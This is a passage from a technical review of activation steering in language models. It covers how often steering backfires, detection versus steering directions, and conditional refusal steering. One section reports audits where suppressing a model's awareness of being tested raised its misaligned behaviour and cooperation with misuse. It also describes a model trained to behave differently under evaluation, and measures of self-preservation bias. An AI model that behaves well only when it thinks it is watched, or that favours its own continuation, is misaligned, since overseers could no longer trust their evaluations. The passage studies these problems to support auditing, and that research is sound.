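| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | Remaining gap only | 0.68% | 14.92 | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | All three terms | 0.51% | 15.22 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Remaining gap only | 1.21% | 9.83 | 64.2 |
| Llama3-8B | All three terms | 0.72% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from steering with the remaining gap. The extra terms lowered toxicity further in both models, according to both judges, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On Gemma, perplexity and MMLU scores were also slightly worse with the extra terms.

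### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average improvement can hide inputs on which steering backfires. Tan and colleagues measured this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. For each question they computed

m = logit(desired answer) − logit(other answer)

where the logit is the model's score for an answer before it converts scores to probabilities. Suppose steering raises m from 1.0 to 2.5 on one question and lowers it from 0.5 to −0.2 on another. The average rises by 0.4, but on the second question the model has switched to the undesired answer.

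Such reversals are common. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 of these behaviours in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Steering lowered m on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable, where the vector was as likely to push an answer the wrong way as the right way. Tan and colleagues had found several behaviours for which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions.

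Some of the variation comes from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer is labelled A or B. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options in the training data so that each letter was the desired answer equally often, but the vectors still worked better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter depended on the behaviour. Steering also became weaker on average when they changed the system prompt or the user's instructions.

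Other failures seem to occur because the behaviour has no single direction. Braun and colleagues compared the difference within each training pair to the average difference. When the pairs pointed in similar directions, the vector had a larger effect and backfired less often. It also worked better when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. A developer can compute both measures from the training data before steering.

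Rewording the training prompts helped much less. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, and no kind was consistently better than the others, even though vectors for the same behaviour could be almost perpendicular (cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86).

These experiments used older chat models and judged a single answer token, and a lower m does not always change the answer. Reversals might be more or less common in long replies from current models. Either way, a developer who wants steering to prevent a harmful action needs to know how often it fails on individual inputs, which the average effect does not show.

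### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Auditors use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it represents the situation as a test. They estimate a direction for "this is an evaluation", suppress it, repeat the same tests and compare the results. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that models do not always write down that they are aware of being tested, so reading transcripts can miss it.

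*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports a test of the method on a model trained to add type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluation but not in ordinary use. Adding a steering vector during evaluation made the model act as though it were in ordinary use. The researchers could check this result because they knew how the model had been trained to behave in ordinary use, which auditors would not know beforehand in a real audit.

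Anthropic applied this kind of steering before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that the team used contrasting statements that a scenario was real or fictional, as well as SAE latents related to evaluations. Steering made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested, and sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses.

The 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 gave a similar result. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing these representations led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The model cooperated more with harmful system prompts and with misuse, while other measures changed little. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in deployment than the tests indicate. Alternatively, noticing that a request looks like a test may be part of how the model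 recognises misuse, and so may help it do so in deployment too.

Steering could also raise misbehaviour by disrupting the model, so auditors need to compare their vector with random ones of the same size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports such a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering along the direction that separates evaluation from ordinary use changed the results of three different tasks, and the random vectors reproduced none of the changes. Accuracy on general tests dropped modestly.

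An unchanged result is harder to interpret. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed its self-preservation score, while amplifying it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's unsteered replies, so there may have been little to suppress. Suppression can also be incomplete. According to Mowshowitz, steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested but seemed to have little effect on awareness that the model did not express. An auditor would have to show that the suppression worked, on individual transcripts as well as on average, before treating an unchanged score as reassuring.

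## Why a good detector can be a poor steering direction

A detector has to score examples with a feature higher than examples without it, while a steering vector has to change what the later layers compute. Wu and colleagues tested the same vectors on both tasks in AxBench, their 2025 benchmark, and found that linear probes were among the best detectors but among the worst steering vectors.

### One benchmark for both tasks

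AxBench covers 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE latents for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote half of them to include the concept, and the other half are ordinary replies from the Gemma model. The roughly 72 test examples per concept also include hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about bridges over water, a hard negative could be a reply about the card game bridge.

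In the detection test, each method scores every token, then combines the token scores into a single passage score. The paper says in one place that this score is the maximum and in another that it is the mean, so it is unclear which rule produced the published AUROCs.

In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept while the method changes its hidden states. A language model then rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

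score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0, so a fluent, relevant reply that never mentions the concept scores 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored highest on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
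|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent with the best training AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference and the linear probe detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high for steering. In the two SAE rows, choosing the latent by its AUROC made detection much better but steering slightly worse.

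The detection test is also fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words had an AUROC of 0.914. A probe could therefore score well by recognising words already in the text, whereas steering has to make the model write those words.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector w for both tasks. It scores each token with

a_t = max(0, w · h_t)

During training, the method averages the k highest token scores, multiplies the direction w by that average, and adds the result to every hidden state. It then adjusts w to make the replies that contain the concept more likely, while penalizing scores outside the top k. Because the scores set the size of the added vector, w has to both detect the concept and make the model produce it.

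On the 2B model at layer 10, ReFT-r1 had a steering score of 0.633, close to the 0.698 for prompting. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.40 to 0.63, while prompting scored about 1.07. A vector trained only to produce the concept did much worse, scoring 0.026, but Wu and colleagues did not fix its length as they did for the other methods, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

The poor result for SAEs may reflect how Wu and colleagues chose the latents. *Steering LLMs?*, a self-described "partial rebuttal" from May 2026, selects and labels latents with a supervised procedure and reports scores close to those of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA averaged 0.615 in AxBench, so well-chosen latents would steer several times better than the original results suggested, though still worse than prompting. The procedure needs labelled data, which removes one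 of the advantages of SAEs. Wu and colleagues also used labels when they picked latents by AUROC, but this didn't improve steering, so the criterion used to select latents seems to matter more than having labels.

### How a detector can point the wrong way

A small example shows how the best detector can differ from the best steering direction. Suppose that hidden states have two dimensions, that the average negative example is (0, 0), and that the average positive one is (1, 0.5). Within each class, the two coordinates usually rise and fall together, with the covariance

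Σ_W = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The shared variation might come from something unrelated to the feature, such as how formal the text is.

The Fisher discriminant described earlier, Σ_W⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), is proportional to (0.55, −0.40) here. Its weight on the second coordinate is negative, even though the feature raises that coordinate, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels much of the variation that the two coordinates share. For example, a formal text without the feature might have the hidden state (1, 1). It scores 1.5 on the mean difference, above the average positive's 1.25, but 0.15 on the Fisher discriminant, below the average positive's 0.35.

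If both classes follow normal distributions with this covariance, the AUROC of a direction w is

AUROC = Φ( w · (μ₊ − μ₋) / √(2 wᵀΣ_W w) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.73 for the mean difference and 0.83 for the Fisher discriminant.

The Fisher direction is worse for steering than the mean difference. Adding the mean difference to the average negative example, (0, 0), gives the average positive example, (1, 0.5). A push of the same length along the Fisher direction gives (0.90, −0.66), which lowers the second coordinate instead of raising it. The resulting state is unusual for either class. Its first coordinate exceeds its second by 1.56, whereas the average gap is 0 for negatives and 0.5 for positives, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

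Multiplying the Fisher direction by the covariance recovers the mean difference:

Σ_W (0.55, −0.40) = (0.19, 0.095) = 0.19 × (1, 0.5)

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives a general version of this identity, drawing on earlier work in brain imaging. A detector's weights separate the feature from other variation, while the mean difference is how hidden states differ on average when the feature is present.

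The regularisation described earlier adds λI to the covariance, and varying λ gives a range of directions between the two. The cosine in the table is the fraction of a steering vector's length that lies along the mean difference.

| λ | Unit direction | AUROC | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (0.81, −0.59) | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | (0.88, −0.47) | 0.82 | 0.58 |
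| 1 | (1.00, 0.06) | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The example assumes that a model's output responds to movement along the mean difference, which only an experiment on a real model can show.

### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker ran that experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built 14 directions, from λ close to zero up to the mean difference, and used each both to detect a feature and to steer. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the example above, τ is 1.

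The two features were truthfulness, drawn from true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, and sentiment, drawn from 2,000 Yelp reviews. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

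A direction could look better simply because it disturbs the model more, so the researchers compared all directions at the same side effect. They measured the side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_T)

Here p₀ and p_T are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much they differ. Each direction's steering effect was measured at the strength where K reached a fixed small value.

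The table gives the values of λ that worked best for each use, including any that were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ, which is close to the best detector, as a fraction of the mean difference's effect.

| Feature | Model | Best for detecting | Best for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
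| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In every row, the best steering directions lie closer to the mean difference than the best detectors do. The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.89.

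How well the sentiment detector steered depended on the texts. In the main runs, where it seemed to steer well, the researchers fitted the directions on the first 120 words of each review but steered on prompts that contained only 24. When they used the same prompts for both, the directions near the best detector steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the mean difference. An intermediate direction had steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but with matched texts this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The value of 1.30 for truthfulness in Gemma mostly reflects a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell to a third when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt.

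They then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, for a total of 60 combinations of layer, model and feature. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detection directions were, though the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering with the mean difference had little effect. The relative order of the best steering and detection directions is therefore robust for these two features, but the results don't reliably establish exactly where the best steering direction lies.

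The geometry of the worked example explains much of the gap. If only movement along the mean difference affects the output, then

effect of w / effect of mean difference ≈ cosine × (strength of w / strength of mean difference)

where both strengths are those that produce the same side effect. Near the detector end, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the fixed side effect allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along the mean difference. The formula predicted the shape of the steering curve well in all six cases (correlations of 0.91 to 1.00). It was less accurate about size. For truthfulness at λ = τ, it predicted 0.33 for both Qwen and Gemma, and the measured values were 0.25 and 0.64.

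These effects are changes in probabilities, so a direction with a large effect might still leave the model's answer unchanged.

### Transferring directions between models

A developer might want to reuse a direction from one model in another. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between each pair of models, then tested how well both kinds of direction transferred.

A probe and a steering vector need opposite corrections when coordinates change scale, as the rescaling example in the first section showed. The researchers therefore multiplied steering vectors by the map from the first model to the second, and multiplied probes by the transpose of the map from the second model to the first.

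The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the second model's own probes' margin over chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if a model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the transferred one 0.90, the share is 0.40/0.46, or 87%. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and this share was smaller than the probes' share in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

This is only a tendency. The 12 comparisons cover three models and two features, and nine were inconclusive under rules the researchers had set in advance. AUROC also understates differences when scores are close to 1. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79%, and their advantage held in nine of the 12 comparisons. The maps were less accurate on texts about truthfulness and sentiment than on neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering.

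### Steering errors towards "I don't know"

In a more practical test, Sadeghi and Becker tried to make models decline questions they would otherwise get wrong. They asked 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question, a model gave its most likely answer first, then five random samples. When none of the six answers was correct, they called a wrong first answer uncertain if at most two samples repeated it and confident if at least four did.

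The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations on questions where none of the six answers was correct and on questions where at least one was. In a gated version, the researchers steered only when a probe at the end of the prompt predicted that no correct answer would appear. The table gives the increase in "I don't know" answers in percentage points.

| Questions | Steering | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
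|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | Always | 44.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 |
| Uncertain errors | Gated by the probe | 28.9 | 25.2 | 17.4 |
| Correct answers | Always | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Correct answers | Gated by the probe | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Steering turned many uncertain errors into "I don't know", while a random direction with the same side effect changed 1% to 9% of them. But steering changed only 2% to 5% of confident errors, the errors that most need a warning. It also rarely produced a correct answer. Among wrong answers where at least one sample had been correct, steering corrected 3% to 11% and the random direction corrected 6% to 9%.

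Gating with the probe protected correct answers in Llama and Qwen, but only Qwen met the researchers' target of keeping 80% of the benefit while losing at most half as many correct answers. Steering every question more weakly can also reduce this loss, so they compared the two approaches at an equal loss of correct answers. Gating converted more uncertain errors in all three models (29% against 25% in Llama, 25% against 12% in Qwen and 17% against 15% in Gemma). The probe was not clearly the better gate, however, because gating by the model's uncertainty about its first answer token met the target in Llama, though not in the other two.

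In Qwen and Gemma, steering with the probe direction for this feature worked nearly as well as steering with the mean difference. In Llama, the probe direction converted 32% of uncertain errors, compared with 44% for the mean difference.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive what determines the effect of a push on one particular text. They measure how strongly the output expresses a concept by P, the total probability of the next tokens that express it. Let r_y be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, and let p_y be the probability of token y, so that

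P = Σ_y r_y p_y

Adding a small vector v to a hidden state changes the logits by

Δz ≈ J v

where J is the Jacobian from the hidden state to the logits. The probabilities must still add up to one, so a token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average:

Δp_y ≈ p_y (Δz_y − m), where m = Σ_j p_j Δz_j

Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives

ΔP ≈ Σ_y r_y p_y (Δz_y − m)

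The right-hand side is the covariance between r and Δz, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance equals two standard deviations multiplied by a correlation, so

ΔP ≈ σ(Δz) · σ(r) · corr(r, Δz)

The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), so it is small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. The third, alignment, is how closely the changes in the logits match the concept's tokens.

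Suppose the concept is green, and the next token is "green" with probability 0.2, "blue" with probability 0.5 and "the" with probability 0.3. If a push raises only the logit of "green", by 1, then responsiveness and capacity (the two standard deviations) are both 0.4, alignment (the correlation) is 1, and P rises by about 0.16. If the push also raises the logit of "blue" by 2, capacity increases to 0.87 but alignment drops to −0.11, so P falls by about 0.04 even though the logit of "green" has gone up. If "green" had started at a probability of 0.001, responsiveness would be 0.03 instead of 0.4.

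Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, or roughly 1% of the dimensions, and the important directions changed from text to text. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than linear probes. A probe can use any direction that separates its training examples, including one that hardly affects the later layers.

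Responsiveness limits how far steering can change the output. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by steering went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. That is still a wide range, since 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens.

Alignment depended heavily on the text. When the researchers took the direction that would best promote a concept in one text and applied it to another, its alignment was at most 40% of that of the second text's own best direction. They also steered towards "green" in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The last token had the most capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Steering at that earlier word had an estimated effect on the answer 3.2 times larger. A fixed vector can therefore work on one text but have the opposite effect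 on another, which may help explain why steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way in the tests by Braun and colleagues.

In a larger test, the researchers steered with mean differences on 16,000 web texts. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. The formula guarantees this pattern for very small pushes, and the test adds evidence that it also holds for pushes large enough to use in practice.

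### Restricting a probe to directions that affect the output

Shafran and Geva used capacity to build what they call causal probes. For each concept, they averaged each direction's capacity over many texts and the next several tokens, and kept the 128 directions with the highest averages. They then trained an ordinary linear probe, but after each training step removed any part of it that lay outside the span of those directions.

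They steered replies to 16 neutral openings and scored the replies for the concept and for fluency. Steering with causal probes instead of ordinary ones raised the median score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The researchers call this a 3% reduction, but the error rate rose by about half, from 6.2% to 9.6%.

The experiment supports the explanation that ordinary probes steer poorly partly because their directions have little effect on the output. It is weaker evidence that developers should use causal probes, because these probes often performed only about as well as the mean difference, which doesn't require a Jacobian.

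### AUROC as a guide to control

A noisy estimate of a direction is likely to both detect and steer poorly, so a higher AUROC might still predict better control. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. For each model, they took the mean difference between cases where it gave in and cases where it held firm on the same question, then removed that direction from the hidden states at every layer. The table shows how often the models switched to a wrong answer.

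| Model | AUROC | Before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction has a causal effect. Three models are too few to establish this, especially when they differ in size and family. The interval for the smallest model also includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B separated the two outcomes better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, so statistical significance alone did not predict an effect. The study did not test adding the direction, which could give different results from removing it.

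*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) showed that high AUROCs did not guarantee control. Cadile wrote system prompts that told a model to put either people's wellbeing or its task first, and took the mean difference in activations between the resulting texts. At the best layer, this direction detected empathy with an AUROC between 0.996 and 1.00 in all three models. Steering succeeded in 61.7% of cases in Phi-3-mini and 65.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. In an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded in 94.4% of attempts to increase empathy, but attempts to reduce empathy produced empty replies or repeated words.

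This study used the same mean difference as both the detector and the steering vector, so replacing a probe with the mean difference could not have closed the gap between detection and steering. The study had only 15 pairs of test texts and three steering scenarios. With so few test texts, 5% of random directions had AUROCs above 0.857.

### When to reuse a probe direction

Reusing a probe direction for steering is reasonable when it lies close to the mean difference, which is easy to check by computing the cosine between the two. Strong regularisation makes this more likely. In the "I don't know" test, Sadeghi and Becker chose the regularisation strength λ by cross-validation and got values from 3τ to 32τ. These values put the probes further towards the mean difference than the best detectors for truthfulness. Steering along the probe directions affected uncertain errors 73% to 100% as strongly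 as steering along the mean difference.

A probe direction with a high cosine similarity to the mean difference can still steer poorly if the mean difference itself does, as it often did in AxBench. A developer therefore needs to test the probe direction on the outputs that matter and compare it with the mean difference and a random direction, at strengths that cause the same level of side effects. The test should use the same kinds of text and token positions as the real application.

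A model may use a feature even if steering with a probe direction for that feature fails. In the worked example, a model that responded only to the second coordinate would be using the feature, but steering along the Fisher direction would move it away from the feature.

A developer who has the labelled hidden states needed to fit a probe often doesn't need to reuse the probe for steering. Subtracting one class's average hidden state from the other's gives the mean difference, and storing this second vector takes very little memory. Someone who has only a published probe, without its training data, may be more tempted to reuse it. They can instead estimate the mean difference without labels by multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance of hidden states from similar texts, as in the worked example. The result is exact only if the probe is an unregularised Fisher discriminant and the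 mix of texts matches its training data, so the estimate would need the same tests as any other steering vector.

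## Steering only when a detector fires

A refusal vector is a steering vector that makes a model decline requests. Adding it to every input makes the model decline harmless requests too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 46% to 100%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 0% to 96%. For example, the steered model refused to name two countries that use the euro.

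Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) uses a condition vector c to detect a kind of request and a behaviour vector v to change the response. If the condition holds, CAST adds v, scaled by α, to the hidden state h at each steered layer. Otherwise, it leaves h unchanged. Developers can choose the two vectors separately, which helps because a direction that detects well often steers poorly.

### How CAST works

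To build the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. They combined each instruction with 100 pairs of reply openings, where each pair had one refusal ("Sorry I can't") and one compliant opening ("Sure! Let me"), to get 10,000 contrast pairs. They averaged the hidden states over the opening only, so that the vector would capture refusal rather than the instruction's topic.

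For the condition vector, they used 4,050 harmful prompts written by a language model in the style of SORRY-Bench, a test set with 45 categories of harm. They paired each prompt with a random Alpaca instruction and averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt.

At each layer, CAST subtracts a mean from the hidden states and takes the first principal component. The CAST paper describes this mean as the average of all examples, in which case the component would capture the largest source of variation among the prompts, which may not be harm. *PatchBench* (2026), which re-implements CAST, calls the method "pairwise PCA", which suggests subtracting the midpoint of each pair instead. The two members of a pair then become d/2 and −d/2, where d is their difference. These average to zero, so the centering step in standard PCA software changes nothing and doesn't cancel the mean difference, whereas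 in the earlier example it did.

A program then tests different ways to check the condition, varying the layer within the first half of the model, the threshold, and whether the condition is met above or below that threshold. It keeps the combination with the highest F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of positives caught) on the training prompts. The researchers choose the steering layers and strength by hand. In the small Qwen model, CAST checks the condition at layer 8 and steers at layers 10 to 20.

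CAST checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST adds the behaviour vector in every later forward pass, so steering affects the whole reply. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST's official code, describes the same single check. Checking only once saves computation, but CAST does not test the condition on the reply.

### A similarity without a sign

CAST compares the hidden state with its own projection onto the condition vector:

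proj_c h = ((h · c) / (c · c)) c

The cosine between the two simplifies to

cos(h, proj_c h) = |h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

This is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. If c = (1, 0), the states (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6, although their cosines are 0.6 and −0.6. No threshold could therefore separate harmful prompts with a cosine of 0.6 from harmless ones with a cosine of −0.6. CAST works only if one class is closer to perpendicular to c than the other. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, the harmful prompts are closer to perpendicular, so the rule is to steer when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048.

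In practice, Lee and colleagues use cos(h, tanh(proj_c h)), which they say behaves more predictably. The tanh function keeps each coordinate of the projection between −1 and 1 and hardly changes small ones. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), h and −h still get the same score. Luo and colleagues describe their version of CAST as using the cosine between h and c, which gives h and −h opposite scores. Results reported for "CAST" may therefore come from different detectors.

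### Results on seven models

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with CAST.

| Model | Harmful: none | Always | CAST | Harmless: none | Always | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
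| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

CAST kept most of the refusals that steering had added for harmful requests and removed nearly all of those it had added for harmless ones. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose training included refusal, refused 76.2% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

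Suppose the small Qwen model receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. With CAST, it would refuse about 45 of the harmful requests and 21 of the 950 harmless ones, so almost a third of the requests it refused would be harmless. Without steering, it would refuse 23 harmful requests and no harmless ones. With the vector always on, it would refuse all 50 harmful requests and 916 harmless ones.

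The test was probably easier than real use. The 4,050 harmful training prompts seem to be variations of the 450 test requests. There are exactly nine per request, and the paper's appendix describes generating variations of every SORRY-Bench prompt. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca in both training and testing, so the gate could have learned Alpaca's style, and the test had no hard negatives to reveal this.

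The scoring also counted any reply containing words such as "sorry", "harm" or "illegal" as a refusal. It may therefore have counted some harmful answers as refusals, but the same rule applied to every column of the table.

### Combined and reversed conditions

Lee and colleagues also built separate condition vectors for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. GPT-4o rewrote Alpaca prompts to fit each category while keeping their structure, so "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist". For each vector, the negative examples included the original prompts and those from the other categories. This is a better contrast dataset than the one for harm in general, because the prompts share the same structure.

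Conditions can be combined with OR, as in "refuse if the request is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". Each condition has its own layer and threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST checks for legal questions at layer 4 and for hate speech at layer 7, well before steering starts at layer 15. False alarms accumulate as conditions are added. Five conditions that each flag 2.2% of harmless requests would together flag about 10.5% if their errors were independent.

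Subtracting the behaviour vector instead of adding it removes refusals, so a developer can make a model answer one category of prompt and refuse another. However, Lee and colleagues found that combining rules that add refusals with rules that remove them often weakened the added refusals.

Reversing a condition makes the model refuse everything outside one category, which would suit a health assistant. The reversed rule also worked on categories absent from training, such as gambling and malware, because the detector has to recognise only the permitted category. It worked better when that category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, which resemble other requests more closely. Reversal also swaps the consequences of the detector's errors, so a health assistant refuses a legitimate user when the detector misses a health question.

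### Strength that follows the score

CAST either steers the whole reply at full strength or does nothing. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead set the strength separately for every token and layer. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic probe at each layer and uses its output g, between 0 and 1, to mix the original hidden state with the steered one:

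h′ = (1 − g) h + g T(h)

Here T is any steering method. If T(h) = h + λv, the result is h + gλv. With λ = 2, a token with a probe output of 0.05 has 0.1v added to its activation, and one with an output of 0.95 has 1.9v added.

The probe learns to separate examples of the unwanted behaviour from a control set of texts that should not trigger steering. The control set can differ from the examples that define the wanted behaviour. For example, to make a model refuse to discuss bananas, the researchers used refusals as the steering target but ordinary sentences as controls. If the controls had also been refusals, the probe might have fired on any text that wasn't a refusal.

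Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods for reducing toxic continuations. For DSAS, they used 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic and 32 control sentences. The table gives each method's toxicity, in per cent, at the setting with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity by no more than 5% and lowered the MMLU score by no more than 3%.

| Steering | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
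|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition, always on | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Contrastive activation addition with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

CAST beat steering every input on the two Qwen models but did far worse on Gemma. Its perplexity and MMLU score there almost matched the unsteered model's, so the gate may have rarely fired. DSAS was the best of these methods on all three models and also improved two other steering methods. The comparison may not show CAST at its best, since Lee and colleagues had built their condition vector for harm from thousands of prompts.

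Other designs also adjust the steering strength for each input, unlike the feedback method described earlier. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a system in which a classifier first checks whether a request concerns shutting the model down. If it does, the system tries up to five strengths and uses the smallest one that changes the response as required. This limits the side effects of each intervention but requires extra computation.

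### Gates for each dimension

Even when a gate fires correctly, the steering vector changes every coordinate of the hidden state, including those that carry no information about the feature. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two gates for each coordinate.

The separability gate is fixed before use. It keeps a coordinate only if the AUROC of that coordinate alone is far enough from 0.5. With 700 examples of each class, the AUROC must be below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The posterior gate runs at every token. It models the coordinate with one normal distribution for unwanted text and another for wanted text, and it allows steering only if the current value is more likely under the distribution for unwanted text.

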